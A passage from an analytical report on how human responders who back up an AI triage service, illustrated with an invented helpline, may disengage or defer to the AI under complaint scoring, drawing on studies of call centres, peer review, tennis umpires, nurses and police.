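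The agents don't seem to have shortened their calls simply by rushing. Newer agents, whose calls shortened by 17%, put customers on hold less often to look things up or ask a colleague. Longer-serving agents, whose calls shortened by 7%, used fewer filler words and *hedge words*, which soften a statement. Both changes suit a company that answers questions about financial products, but a nurse may have a good reason to hedge, such as saying "it's probably a pulled muscle" because it could be a heart attack. The largest time savings also came from very long calls, and a crisis line should be slow to shorten many of its long calls. The researchers measured speed, style and satisfaction, so their results don't show whether the agents gave more correct answers.

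Both experiments suggest that inexperienced workers have a lot to gain, but another suggests that strong workers may lose out. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* describes a large randomised experiment with sales staff, in which feedback from an "AI supervisor" made the lowest-ranked workers more productive and the highest-ranked less so. The top sellers did worse largely because they engaged customers less efficiently. If the same happened on a helpline, the average could improve while the nurses most likely to notice an aching jaw got worse. But sales rankings may have little to do with the ability to catch an AI's mistakes, and nobody has tested this on responders.

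### Reviewers who received AI feedback

Academic peer reviewers are more like a backstop than debt collectors are, because their job is to find what is wrong with someone else's work. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. About half of the reviews, chosen at random, received feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the submitted paper, and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore its suggestions, which were visible only to them and the programme chairs and played no part in decisions about papers.

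Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly favors the system, since about 16% of the reviews chosen for feedback received none, mostly because the system classified them as already good enough. Even if none of those reviewers revised anything, the rate for the whole chosen group would be 22%, still more than double the control group's. Reviewers who revised after feedback added an average of 80 words. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked these pairs from reviewers who took up most of the suggestions.

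The reviewers had already finished their reviews, and they voluntarily put extra effort into what the AI pointed out. Most of its suggestions were to be more specific. Few challenged a misreading of the paper, because the designers required the system to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. The reviews became clearer, but Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more of the papers' flaws, the equivalent of a catch rate. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used the tool. These reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. Nora might likewise accept an AI's advice to stop repeating questions but reject its view that she should not have called.

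### Writing captions for an AI judge

The reviewers had nothing to gain from the AI, but *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested what people do when an AI's opinion decides their pay. In November 2024 the researchers recruited 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online research, and asked each to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. Participants knew that the judge would look for interest, effort and accuracy. The researchers told 105 of them that ChatGPT would judge their captions and 103 that a human graduate would. Neither group knew that the other existed. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph.

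The judge had to give out the same share of bonuses in both groups, so participants had no reason to work more or less hard based on how lenient they expected the judge to be. Afterwards, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions on a scale from 0 to 9.

| Average per caption | Written for a human judge | Written for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Writing time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
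| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People writing for ChatGPT produced more text in less time. They also pasted text about twice as often, which the researchers treat as a sign of outside help, including help from AI. Pasting explains the time saved, because the difference in writing time disappeared when the researchers compared pasted captions only with other pasted captions, and typed captions only with other typed ones. Captions written for ChatGPT were still longer in both groups, so pasting does not explain the extra length.

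In the main finding on quality, captions written for ChatGPT scored between 12.1% and 20.5% of a *standard deviation* lower than captions of the same length written for a human. A standard deviation measures how far grades typically lie from their average, so this is a small to moderate gap. Before adjusting for length, the graduate students who graded the captions gave slightly higher grades to those written for ChatGPT. Those captions were 22 characters longer, and the graders gave about one extra point per 100 characters. The extra length alone should have raised the grades by about 0.22 points, but they were only 0.10 points higher, which suggests that the writers padded their captions.

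This adjustment calls for caution because the judge's identity changed how long the captions were, so comparing captions of equal length no longer compares two random groups. People who write 240 characters for an AI might differ from people who write 240 for a person. Without the adjustment, ChatGPT's grades indicate worse work, but the human grades do not. The human grades also showed no significant difference between the groups when captions with and without pasted text were analyzed separately. The evidence that length and pasting increased is much stronger than the evidence that quality fell.

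Motivation may explain part of the result. Participants with a human judge expected to be happier about a high score, regardless of what it paid, than participants with an AI judge (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). An employer may not think that difference is worth the cost of human grading. Grading every caption by hand cost $6,480 and took each of the three students about 54 hours. ChatGPT graded them for $11.67, plus a day of programming.

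For the Ashby Line, Almog, Lippman and Martin's experiment makes it plausible that a responder who knows an AI will read her notes writes longer ones and uses software to help. It is weaker evidence about whether she would check the intake AI, because captioning had no unscored task to neglect and the writer of a bad caption missed out on a dollar at most. Participants also worked for only a little over an hour, whereas Nora has months to learn what scores well. Finally, the experiment replaced a human judge with an AI, but at services such as Long Beach most calls had no judge before, since supervisors could hear only a small sample. Dispatchers there might do better work when an AI judges them than when nobody does, even if they would do better still for a person.

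### Umpires and the less embarrassing mistake

Professional tennis offers years of data on experts whose mistakes an AI could expose. In 2006 tournaments began to let players challenge an umpire's call and have Hawk-Eye, a camera system, decide where the ball had landed. A player had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. A large screen showed the verdict to the whole crowd. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares 109 men's singles matches from before the change with 589 from after. Hawk-Eye, whose average error is 3.6 millimetres, or about a twentieth of the width of a ball, had already been recording balls at the earlier matches, so the researchers knew which calls had been wrong.

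Before the change, the umpires got 13.9% of close calls wrong, where a close call is any ball landing within 100 millimetres of a line. Afterwards the mistake rate fell by about 8%, or 1.1 percentage points, but this is weak evidence of improvement because it is not statistically significant after allowing for differences between points and matches. The researchers found a clearer improvement in rallies, where mistakes on close calls fell by 17%, and none for serves. An umpire knows roughly where a serve will land and is already watching that spot. During a rally the ball could land almost anywhere, so umpires can improve more by paying closer attention.

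When a ball landed within 20 millimetres of the line, however, umpires became more likely to call it in, whichever side it landed on. The share of these balls that they called in rose from 42.8% to 49%. They made fewer mistakes than before on balls that landed just inside the line, but became 34% more likely to make a mistake on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, an increase of 8.5 percentage points.

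The rules of tennis give umpires more reason to avoid wrongly calling a ball out than wrongly calling it in. If an umpire calls a ball in and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger wins the point. If the umpire calls it out and it was in, the call has stopped the rally, and the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it, often in front of a furious player. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues fitted a model of an umpire who weighs the effort of paying attention against the consequences of each kind of mistake. They estimate that umpires came to care 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. The organisers did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires in those years, so embarrassment and arguments on court were probably enough to shift their calls. The shift took more than a year to develop fully, so a short trial would have missed it.

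Hawk-Eye review resembles complaint scoring more closely than most AI evaluation does, because a dissatisfied person objects to a decision, an AI judges the objection, and the decision-maker must accept the verdict. Nora would be embarrassed by an unnecessary call that woke someone up, while a heart attack she missed would draw less attention. A nurse who responded as the umpires did would become slower to call.

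Better average accuracy could hide an increase in missed serious cases. Suppose the Ashby Line's responders make 100 unnecessary calls a month and miss two of the ten serious cases that the AI wrongly closed, for a total of 102 mistakes. If complaint scoring makes them more careful about whom they disturb, they might make 60 unnecessary calls and miss five serious cases. Their mistakes would fall by 36%, to 65, but the number of people left without help would rise from two to five.

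The pull on Nora might be stronger than on an umpire, because people on the Ashby Line notice an unnecessary call far more often than a missing one. An umpire's two kinds of error were about equally likely to come to light, since players challenged about 45% of the balls wrongly called out and 42% of those wrongly called in. But Nora can take another minute over the record, while an umpire has to call every ball in or out within a moment, and the balls whose calls changed most were so close that more attention could hardly help.

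The tennis study cannot show what happens to a service as a whole when a human backs up the AI, because in tennis the AI backs up the human. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) quotes Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, as saying that final decisions became "way better", even though some of the umpires' own calls got worse. Hawk-Eye could correct those calls when a player objected. On the Ashby Line, Nora corrects the AI's ratings, and nobody overrules her when she leaves a wrong one alone.

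### The dispute at Kaiser Permanente

The closest field case concerns advice nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticise nurses, or summon them to a meeting, for spending more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call time counts towards a monthly performance score. They also said that in the summer of 2024 Kaiser began testing an AI that rated empathy and tone of voice. Nurses petitioned against it and the test ended that November, but managers told union representatives that it might return.

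A Kaiser spokesperson told The Markup that the company does not judge its agents by the average length of their calls or hold them to time limits. He said that any tools in its contact centres support quality assurance and have human oversight. Kaiser also maintains that its evaluations improve patient outcomes. It declined to answer questions about the empathy tool or about automated systems for evaluating nurses.

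These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A manager can ask a nurse about a long call even if no formula turns minutes into a score, and the nurse may still conclude that she is being judged on call length. But an article from the union National Nurses United describes a memo, headed "Verbal warning", in which a manager criticised a nurse's average call times as too long compared with regional figures. If the warning is recent, it is hard to reconcile with Kaiser's statement, but the article gives no clear date. The nurses and their union also have an interest in the outcome, because they were negotiating a new contract in the summer of 2026, with AI as a likely issue. Twenter (2026) was still reporting on the dispute that September, in *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times*.

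Whatever the official metric, some nurses say they have changed how they treat patients. One told The Markup about an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse realised the woman was in shock and needed someone to talk to, but cut short her attempt to comfort her because she feared for her monthly score. Another nurse, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing the call would spoil her average for weeks. The two nurses' different responses to the same pressure fit the telemarketing experiment, in which people reacted very differently to the same monitoring.

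Scoring empathy may not solve the problem either, because a nurse can show signs of empathy without having time to empathise. An advice nurse quoted in the union's article says she has to say "I'm sorry" a certain number of times, even when she is trying to find out whether a caller's airway is clear. NICE's *Case Study*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports that an AI automatically scores empathy and active listening in the pharmacy call centre of Kaiser's Northern California region. The same project aimed to shorten calls. People who have to show more empathy in less time will probably look for the shortest phrases that raise their score.

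Two of the complaints involve work especially close to that of a backstop. Pa Vue, a Kaiser nurse and union representative, remembered losing points for repeating advice to a patient whose unusual symptoms made her worry about the heart. She also said she had seen nurses receive lower scores after they overrode the software's recommendation on their professional judgment, which would be a direct penalty for an override. Her account is one representative's recollection, without figures, and nothing in it suggests that an AI rather than a manager took the points away. But California's legislators took the risk seriously enough to debate a bill in 2026 that would protect doctors and nurses from retaliation when they override an automated recommendation.

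Kaiser's nurses do not back up an AI that answers the phone first. In an interview with KFF Health News, a call-centre nurse described her profession as "the backup to the health care system", which is a wider job than correcting software. The scores also come from performance evaluations, not from patients' complaints. A public records request in 2024 found no complaints to the state regulator from Kaiser patients about call times. That is weak evidence that patients came to no harm, since the woman with cancer had no way of knowing that her nurse had wanted to stay on the line. Kaiser could still reasonably take it as a sign that its patients are content with the length of their calls.

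## Disengagement: doing less of the work that draws complaints

The Kaiser nurse who cut short her attempt to comfort a woman in shock did not resign or protest. She went on taking calls.

Her case fits a strict definition of disengagement, in which a responder stays in the job but, without saying so, does less than she could for callers and less than she believes they need. This excludes someone who has burned out, because she cannot do more, at least for now. It also excludes someone who holds back because she thinks a question would do no good, since she is using her judgement, and someone who quits or openly refuses, since the service then knows what it has lost.

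Tomas, an invented crisis counsellor on the Ashby Line, has a script that requires him to ask every distressed caller about suicide once. If a caller said no after a long pause, he used to ask about the pause, and then whether there were pills in the house. Then two callers complained in one month that he had interrogated them, and the complaint AI rated both complaints at 3. Tomas now asks only the scripted question and accepts the answer.

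| If this is | Tomas | If complaints had no consequences, he would |
|---|---|---|
| disengagement | thinks the follow-up questions help, but avoids them | probably start asking again |
| burnout | is too exhausted to ask them | ask again only once he recovered |
| open resistance | has told his supervisor that he won't ask until the rules change | ask again, as he has said |
| careful restraint | has decided that the questions put callers off | still not ask |

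If he quits, someone else answers the phone. The right-hand column gives a rough test, but the Ashby Line would have to suspend its own rules to run it, and Tomas may not know the answer himself. After a few months of not asking the questions, he could easily come to believe that they never helped. The two callers may even have been right about him, though two complaints are weak evidence. An AI that checks his calls against the script would give him full marks the whole time.

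### Los Angeles, 1998 to 2006

The best-documented case of people pulling back from their work under the threat of complaints comes from the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). In 1997 it emerged that members of an anti-gang squad in the Rampart district had committed serious crimes, including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from the evidence room. The department tightened its handling of complaints the next year and loosened it in late 2002. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) compares how officers worked before, between and after the two changes.

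Starting in 1998, the department sent every complaint from the public to its Internal Affairs Division. Recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department removed 60 officers for misconduct in 1998, up from about 13 a year. Even a baseless complaint kept an officer from getting a promotion or a transfer while the case was open, and in 1999 the average investigation took almost nine months. In a survey that year, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

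By 2002 thousands of cases had piled up. In November the monitor of a federal reform agreement warned that the backlog was holding up the whole process. Five days later the department changed its complaint routing, as it had in 1998. It now let commanding officers set aside complaints they considered frivolous, and it did not publicise the change. The number of complaints it upheld fell from 3,256 in the first half of 2002 to 916 in the first half of 2006.

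Officers responded to the first change by driving past people without stopping, which they called "drive and wave." The panel that reviewed the scandal, quoted in ProMarket, heard that many officers acted only on radio calls so that they never had to justify approaching someone.

Prendergast explains this with a model of an officer who can avoid complaints by not engaging with suspects. In simplified form, an officer who would behave properly engages only if

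gain from acting − effort + risk of doing nothing ≥ risk of acting properly.

An officer's gain from acting is the extra chance of an arrest multiplied by what an arrest is worth to the officer. Acting and doing nothing each carry a risk, which is the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size. Even officers who act properly can be penalized, because encounters get out of hand and investigators make mistakes. Doing nothing is risky only if a victim complains, and victims can rarely tell whether an officer tried. In early 2005, only 9 of the 71 neglect-of-duty complaints the department upheld concerned a failure to investigate.

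The same inequality applies to Nora when she considers ringing the man with the aching jaw. Suppose catching an AI error is worth 5 to her on average, the effort of the call is worth 2, and nobody will ever ask why she did not ring. If ringing carries a 2% chance of a complaint that goes on her file, and she values a clean file at 100, her expected loss from a complaint is 2. She rings, because the net benefit of 3 is greater than that loss. If the line then starts to file milder complaints as well and the chance rises to 4%, the expected loss becomes 4 and she stops ringing, though her skill and her concern for callers have not changed. In the model, oversight can also backfire on people it was not aimed at, so an officer who never used excessive force may be the one who withdraws.

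The main result is that the *arrest-to-crime rate* (arrests divided by recorded crimes) fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and was back at its 1998 level by 2006. For serious crimes such as robbery and burglary, the rate fell by 29% and then recovered about half of the loss. The overall rate fell at 17 of the department's 18 stations. Most of the decline came from 2000 onwards. Prendergast attributes this delay to the slow investigations, since officers needed time to see how complaints affected careers.

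A change in crime across Los Angeles could have produced the same pattern, so Prendergast compares the LAPD with the county's Sheriff's Department, a separate force whose oversight did not change. The Sheriff's Department's arrest-to-crime rate stayed within 4% of its 1998 level. The pattern is also absent at the nine sheriff's stations in areas surrounded by LAPD territory, and in arrests that other agencies, such as the highway patrol, made inside LAPD territory.

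The comparison is convincing about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. When Prendergast compares the two forces crime by crime and station by station, leaving out aggravated assaults because their definition changed, the average fall for serious crimes is between 12% and 26%, depending on the stations and the weight given to common crimes. The recovery could also be due to William Bratton, a chief known for active street policing, who took over the LAPD in October 2002, a few weeks before the complaint rules changed. Comparing the LAPD with the sheriff's department cannot separate his effect from that of the new rules, because he ran only the LAPD.

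Los Angeles and the Ashby Line share the feature that matters most here, a routing rule that gave the same complaint worse consequences for the person it named. They differ in almost every other way. In Los Angeles, human investigators judged the complaints, and the officers were not backing up an AI. A suspect also often wants the officer to do nothing, whereas most people who contact a helpline want help.

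### What an arrest rate measures

Arrests can fall without officers doing less useful work. As Prendergast says, if some officers had been making arrests by illegal means, as the Rampart squad had, a lower rate would partly reflect better policing. Arrests that lead to no charges, or to a verdict of not guilty, also raise the arrest-to-crime rate, but Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, treat them as something a police force should reduce.

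Police officers in Seattle made far fewer stops immediately after a federal investigation began in 2011, particularly for traffic offences and suspicious activity in minority neighbourhoods. In *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, Campbell (2025) found no detectable effect on public safety and concluded that the stops officers no longer made had done little to reduce crime. Measured by the number of stops, the officers disengaged. They may have given up only pointless work, but the count does not show whether they thought the stops were pointless.

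The denominator, recorded crime, has problems too. Police often record a drug offence only when they arrest someone for it, so an officer who ignores an offence lowers both the arrest count and the crime count. Prendergast therefore also divided arrests by the number of phone calls from the public, and by the number of units dispatched, with very similar results.

Outcomes would be better evidence than activity, but they are hard to interpret. Homicides in the LAPD's area rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002, while those in the sheriff's area did not change. Homicides in the LAPD's area fell again after 2002. Prendergast concludes that the withdrawal affected homicides, but cautions that before 1998 they had been falling faster in the LAPD's area than in the sheriff's, which makes the sheriff's area a weaker comparison for homicides than for arrests. He draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

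The Ashby Line would face the same difficulty if it counted reopened contacts. Suppose Nora reopens 60 a month before complaint scoring and 40 after. She has become more efficient if the 20 she dropped were not worth reopening, such as sunburn and lost prescriptions, but she has disengaged if they included people with aching jaws. The count is the same either way, so someone would have to check the closed records to tell which happened.

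### Oversight without withdrawal in Chicago

Studies of the Chicago police mostly found no disengagement. In *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, Ba and Rivera (2019) studied what happened after the police union sent its members memos, which Prendergast describes as warnings about what complaints could do to their careers. Serious complaints fell significantly, with no effect on crime or officers' effort. In a later version, a chapter of Rivera's thesis *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), they used unexpected court rulings that increased oversight but drew little public attention. Reported misconduct also fell after the rulings, and neither crime nor officers' activity changed.

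Studies of discipline for individual officers have similar results. *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2023) found strong evidence that Chicago officers committed less misconduct after the department upheld an allegation against them, and no evidence that they did so by disengaging. Mikdash (2023) found that internal investigations and sanctions did not reduce officers' effort. They also did not reduce the use of force, even when the sanction was a suspension, so officers may have kept up their effort because they ignored the discipline.

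Ba and Rivera attribute the withdrawal of officers in Los Angeles to scandal. Earlier studies measured oversight just after a notorious case, when the public was furious and officers had other reasons to do less. After a major scandal in Chicago, stops and use of force fell and crime rose. In *Policing the Police*, Devi and Fryer report that crime rose after federal and state investigations of police departments when they followed a "viral" incident of deadly force, but fell on average after the others. The effect of a strict complaint investigator may also depend on public mood. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) reports that Chicago officers made more arrests before a scandal if complaints against them went to supervisors who opened more investigations, and that this effect reversed after the scandal.

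Prendergast anticipates this objection. The 2002 change followed no scandal, and the public did not hear of it. The 1998 change did follow one, but arrests fell mainly from 2000 onward, well after the news. They also fell by more than in the years around the riots over the beating of Rodney King, a far bigger public crisis. A similar ratio of arrests to crimes dropped by 18% in those years, compared with 39% between 1998 and 2002.

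The two cities also differed in what an innocent officer stood to lose. In Los Angeles an open case froze an officer's career for months, whatever the outcome. Rozema and Schanzenbach studied officers after the department had found against them. Such officers can avoid a repeat by behaving better, but an officer who has done nothing wrong can avoid a baseless complaint only by meeting fewer people. No study directly tests this explanation, and it does not fully account for the union memos, which warned everybody. If the explanation is right, the Ashby Line is more like the Los Angeles case, because a complaint rated 3 goes on Nora's file before anyone has decided whether she did anything wrong.

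### Doctors who hedge and doctors who avoid

Medicine is closer to Nora's work than policing is. *The impact of complaints procedures on the welfare, health and clinical practise* (Bourne, Wynants and colleagues, 2015) reports on a questionnaire about complaints, emailed in late 2012 to 95,636 members of the British Medical Association. It distinguishes two defensive habits. *Hedging* is excessive caution, such as ordering unnecessary tests or admitting patients who could safely have gone home. *Avoidance* is turning down high-risk patients, avoiding a type of invasive procedure or giving up parts of the job. The questionnaire covered what doctors had done because of their own experience of complaints or, if they had none, a colleague's.

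| Share of doctors reporting | No complaint | Past complaint | Recent or current complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hedging | 81.7% | 82.6% | 88.6% |
| Any avoidance | 46.1% | 42.9% | 49.8% |
| Being less committed and working strictly to the job description | not asked | 20.5% | 27.2% |

The last row comes closest to disengagement, although a doctor who has lost interest is not quite the same as one who is afraid. The figures for hedging and avoidance include doctors who rarely did either. Differences between the groups are small, and doctors with an old complaint reported slightly less avoidance than those who had never had one. Perhaps watching a colleague go through a complaint is enough to change how a doctor works. It is also possible that many doctors would avoid risky patients anyway and cited a reason that appeared in the questionnaire.

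Only 11.4% of the doctors responded, and 8.3% completed the survey. About 3,600 of those who completed it, or 46%, reported avoidance. If none of the other doctors had ever avoided anything, the true share would be under 4%. That assumption is extreme, and the bias could run the other way, since, as Bourne and colleagues point out, the doctors whom complaints hurt most may have avoided the survey. A Dutch survey had a higher response rate. In *The impact of a formal complaint on Dutch dentists' professional practice*, Bruers, van Dam and colleagues (2016) got replies from 43% of the 955 dentists they asked, all of whom had been through a complaints procedure. Of those who replied, 71% reported a considerable impact on how they practised. Some of that impact may have been improvement, however, and neither survey followed people over time to see whether complaints changed them.

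Hedging was much more common than avoidance among the doctors. On a helpline it seems the safer fault, because a nurse who asks too many questions and sends too many people to hospital misses few heart attacks. But doctors hedge partly because patients can trace a missed diagnosis back to them. Callers can rarely trace one back to Nora when she left their contact closed, so complaints could push her towards avoidance more than they push doctors. When the AI has already passed a caller on to her, her position is more like a doctor's, and she might well hedge.

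### When monitoring reduces the willingness to work

Tomas might also do less because he resents the scoring. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that monitoring raises effort by making slacking riskier, but can also lower it where employer and worker have a personal relationship. The worker sees that his employer doesn't trust him, and he may stop giving the effort he used to give freely. Economists call this *crowding out*. A counsellor who reacts this way would not pass the test in the table above, because he might not go back to asking follow-up questions even if the line dropped all consequences.

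David Dickinson and Marie-Claire Villeval tested the idea in a 2008 laboratory experiment. Some participants acted as employers and chose how closely to monitor others working on a real task. Monitoring raised effort, as the standard theory predicts, but beyond a certain level it crowded out motivation. This effect depended on a personal link between employer and worker and on how they shared the proceeds.

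On this theory, an AI monitor should do less damage than a human one because nobody has a personal relationship with it. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) likewise proposed that people mind tracking less when they believe no human is watching. Several experiments have since found the reverse when the tracking is used to evaluate people.

In one experiment in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), 157 American students invented ideas for a theme park over a video call, first in groups and then alone. The researchers told some students that a research assistant was monitoring them and others that an AI was. The AI was really an account the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received the same criticism for producing too few ideas. When they then worked alone, students who had been told the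 monitor was an AI came up with 6.1 attractions on average, compared with 8.4 for those told it was a human. In the AI condition, 31% of students criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% in the human condition.

The assistant had given the criticism in person and the AI had given it in writing, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people and used written messages for everyone. People under the AI still had fewer ideas, 6.2 against 7.7, though the gap was smaller. They also felt less free, but this feeling did not predict how many ideas they had, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

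Both experiments compare two kinds of monitoring and have no unmonitored group, so they cannot show that AI monitoring leads to less effort than no monitoring. Inventing fairground rides for five minutes for course credit is also very different from working a night shift. In the caption experiment by Almog, Lippman and Martin, where money depended on the verdict, people wrote more for an AI judge. However, in Schlund and Zitek's set-up, as on the Ashby Line but not in the caption experiment, everyone received a negative verdict that did not depend on how well they had done. One student objected that the monitoring "wasn't that accurate".

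The purpose of the monitoring affected people's intention to quit more than whether an AI or a person did it. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, their intention to quit averaged 5.20 on a seven-point scale if an AI analysed the calls and 4.92 if a person did, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the purpose was only to help them develop, the averages were 4.34 with an AI and 4.55 with a person. This is only indirect evidence about disengagement, because the job was imaginary and the study measured intention to quit.

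In a newer explanation, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue that workers' reactions to algorithmic surveillance depend on *decontextualisation*, in which software judges what somebody did apart from the circumstances. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* draws on three rounds of surveys of 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. On the Ashby Line, the complaint AI judges Nora's fourteen questions without the intake record that prompted them. She has no other way to explain the call to it, and might reasonably decide to make fewer calls.

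### Recorded agents and crisis counsellors

No one has yet measured withdrawal in working call centres, although monitoring is widespread. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in British telecoms and finance call centres in November 2025 and found that 81.3% were under constant voice recording. Recording typically comes with *sentiment analysis*, in which software rates the emotional tone of a call. In separate interviews, union representatives from eight call centres said that these scores could move the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. An agent who normally earns a monthly bonus of £200 could gain or lose up to £80, with basic pay unaffected. The representatives have an interest in making the scores look bad.

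Some agents saw their scores drop after the software arrived and could not find out why. Representatives suspected that the software reacted to accents and might disadvantage neurodiverse staff. Agents who don't know what lowered their scores can't fix the problem, so they might avoid doing anything unusual. It is unknown whether agents did this, because the published findings concern stress and perceived fairness. Agents felt less negative about the tools where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

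Counsellors on an American crisis line responded to new performance measures by doing more than the rules suggested. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis interviewed seven managers and 21 counsellors in Missouri about the changes that followed the launch of the 988 line in 2022. According to WashU's *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment*, counsellors sometimes stayed on the phone beyond the recommended limit or adapted a standard safety plan to each caller. Theresa Anasti, the lead author, said they "weren't necessarily 'breaking rules'" but using their expertise. The researchers credit strong morale to managers who were open about the new measures.

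These counsellors do the same work as Tomas, and they bent the rules in their callers' favour. This is the most direct evidence against assuming that responders disengage when their work is measured. But the university's account doesn't mention AI scoring or complaints, and the limits the counsellors stretched were recommendations. Interviews are also a poor way to detect disengagement, because few counsellors would tell a researcher that they had stopped asking callers about pills.

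### Staying in the role with an AI's help

People who did less work used to leave gaps that a manager could notice, such as an unwritten note or an unopened record. An AI that writes plausible notes can fill those gaps. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models this for academic peer review, where reviewers get little or no pay and some let an AI write the report.

In the model, a reviewer can decline an invitation, accept and read the paper, or accept and submit an AI's report without reading. Accepting takes time and commits the reviewer to deadlines. A proper report earns the reviewer full credit, while an AI's report earns partial credit, which increases as the AI gets better at sounding plausible. Reading takes less effort for conscientious reviewers than for others.

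Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting a review request lowers a reviewer's payoff by 4, submitting a proper report raises it by 10, and the effort of reading the paper is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across 100 potential reviewers. A reviewer who reads the paper then gets 10 − 4 = 6, minus her effort. If an AI's report earns 30% of the credit, submitting one gives her 3 − 4 = −1, so nobody does. Once it earns 40%, she breaks even, and people who would have declined start to accept.

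| Credit for an AI's report | Accept | Read the paper | Submit an AI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 80 |

At the threshold, the share of reports that rest on real reading drops from 100% to 60% because 40 newcomers submit reports without contributing any judgement of their own. The number of people who read stays the same. Hakobyan describes the threshold as a sudden collapse in reviewers' effort, but the original readers stop reading only as the AI improves further, and by then the journal has more reports than ever.

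Checking closed contacts on the Ashby Line is voluntary in much the same way. Suppose the line starts counting the contacts each responder checks and gives everyone an assistant that drafts the check note. A responder who used to skip the list can now have the assistant write "reviewed, rating appropriate" forty times a night. She risks no complaint, because she rings nobody, and her count looks excellent. Nora, who needs several minutes to read a record properly, looks slow by comparison.

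The model is purely theoretical and leaves out most of the reasons a nurse on a night shift keeps reading records. It also assumes that reviewers don't expect to be caught using AI, even where the journal screens reports for it. Hakobyan does cite one piece of supporting evidence from real conferences, where reviewers who used AI took less part in the discussions with authors that follow a review. But those reviewers may have been less committed from the start, in which case AI only made it possible for them to accept reviewing work and didn't reduce their effort.

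## Deference: agreeing with the AI without checking

A responder whose assistant writes "reviewed, rating appropriate" forty times a night knows she has not read the records. But Nora could also fail the man with the aching jaw without feeling she had skipped anything, because ratings of 1 are nearly always right.

Deference differs from disengagement in what the responder believes. A disengaged responder does less than she thinks callers need, whereas one who defers to the AI may think callers are already getting the help they need. She may be right about almost all of them, which makes deference hard to define.

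### When agreement counts as deference

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on how people work with autopilots and other automated systems, and tried to explain two failures together. *Automation complacency* is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. It happens when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. On the Ashby Line, the phone keeps ringing with 3s and 4s, so Nora only skims the list of closed contacts. A quieter shift would help with this. *Automation bias* is following an automated cue instead of looking for other information or weighing it properly. Nora reads about the aching jaw, sees the 1, and concludes that the man must have toothache, a mistake that a quieter shift wouldn't help her avoid.

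Both differ from justified reliance on a system that is usually right. Suppose the intake AI closes 5,000 contacts a month and ten of those callers are seriously ill. A responder who always agreed with the AI would be right about 99.8% of the closed contacts. Suppose also that the line instructs responders to read the caller's own words before leaving a rating unchanged. If Nora reads them, finds nothing worrying and leaves the rating at 1, her reliance is justified even if the caller later turns out to be ill. If she doesn't read them because the AI is usually right, she is deferring, even though her belief about the AI is correct.

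Responders have the list in order to find the serious cases that the AI misses, which in this example are its ten errors. Trusting the AI is understandable when it is right 499 times out of 500, but a responder who does so without checking will miss all ten. The 99.8% accuracy is also an average over complaints as different as sunburn, lost prescriptions and aching jaws. In the earlier example, callers with jaw pain and indigestion had a one in ten chance of a heart attack, and Nora can't tell that she has such a caller until she reads the record.

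The objection holds if reading the records almost never turns anything up. The instruction to read them then wastes everyone's time, and the service is at fault. Whether a responder defers therefore depends on what the role requires, and a sensible service would base those requirements on what checking is worth.

### Why people check less as the AI improves

A person who checks an AI's work can stop when another minute costs more than it is likely to gain. At that point,

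cost of one more minute = error rate × chance that the minute reveals the error × value of catching it.

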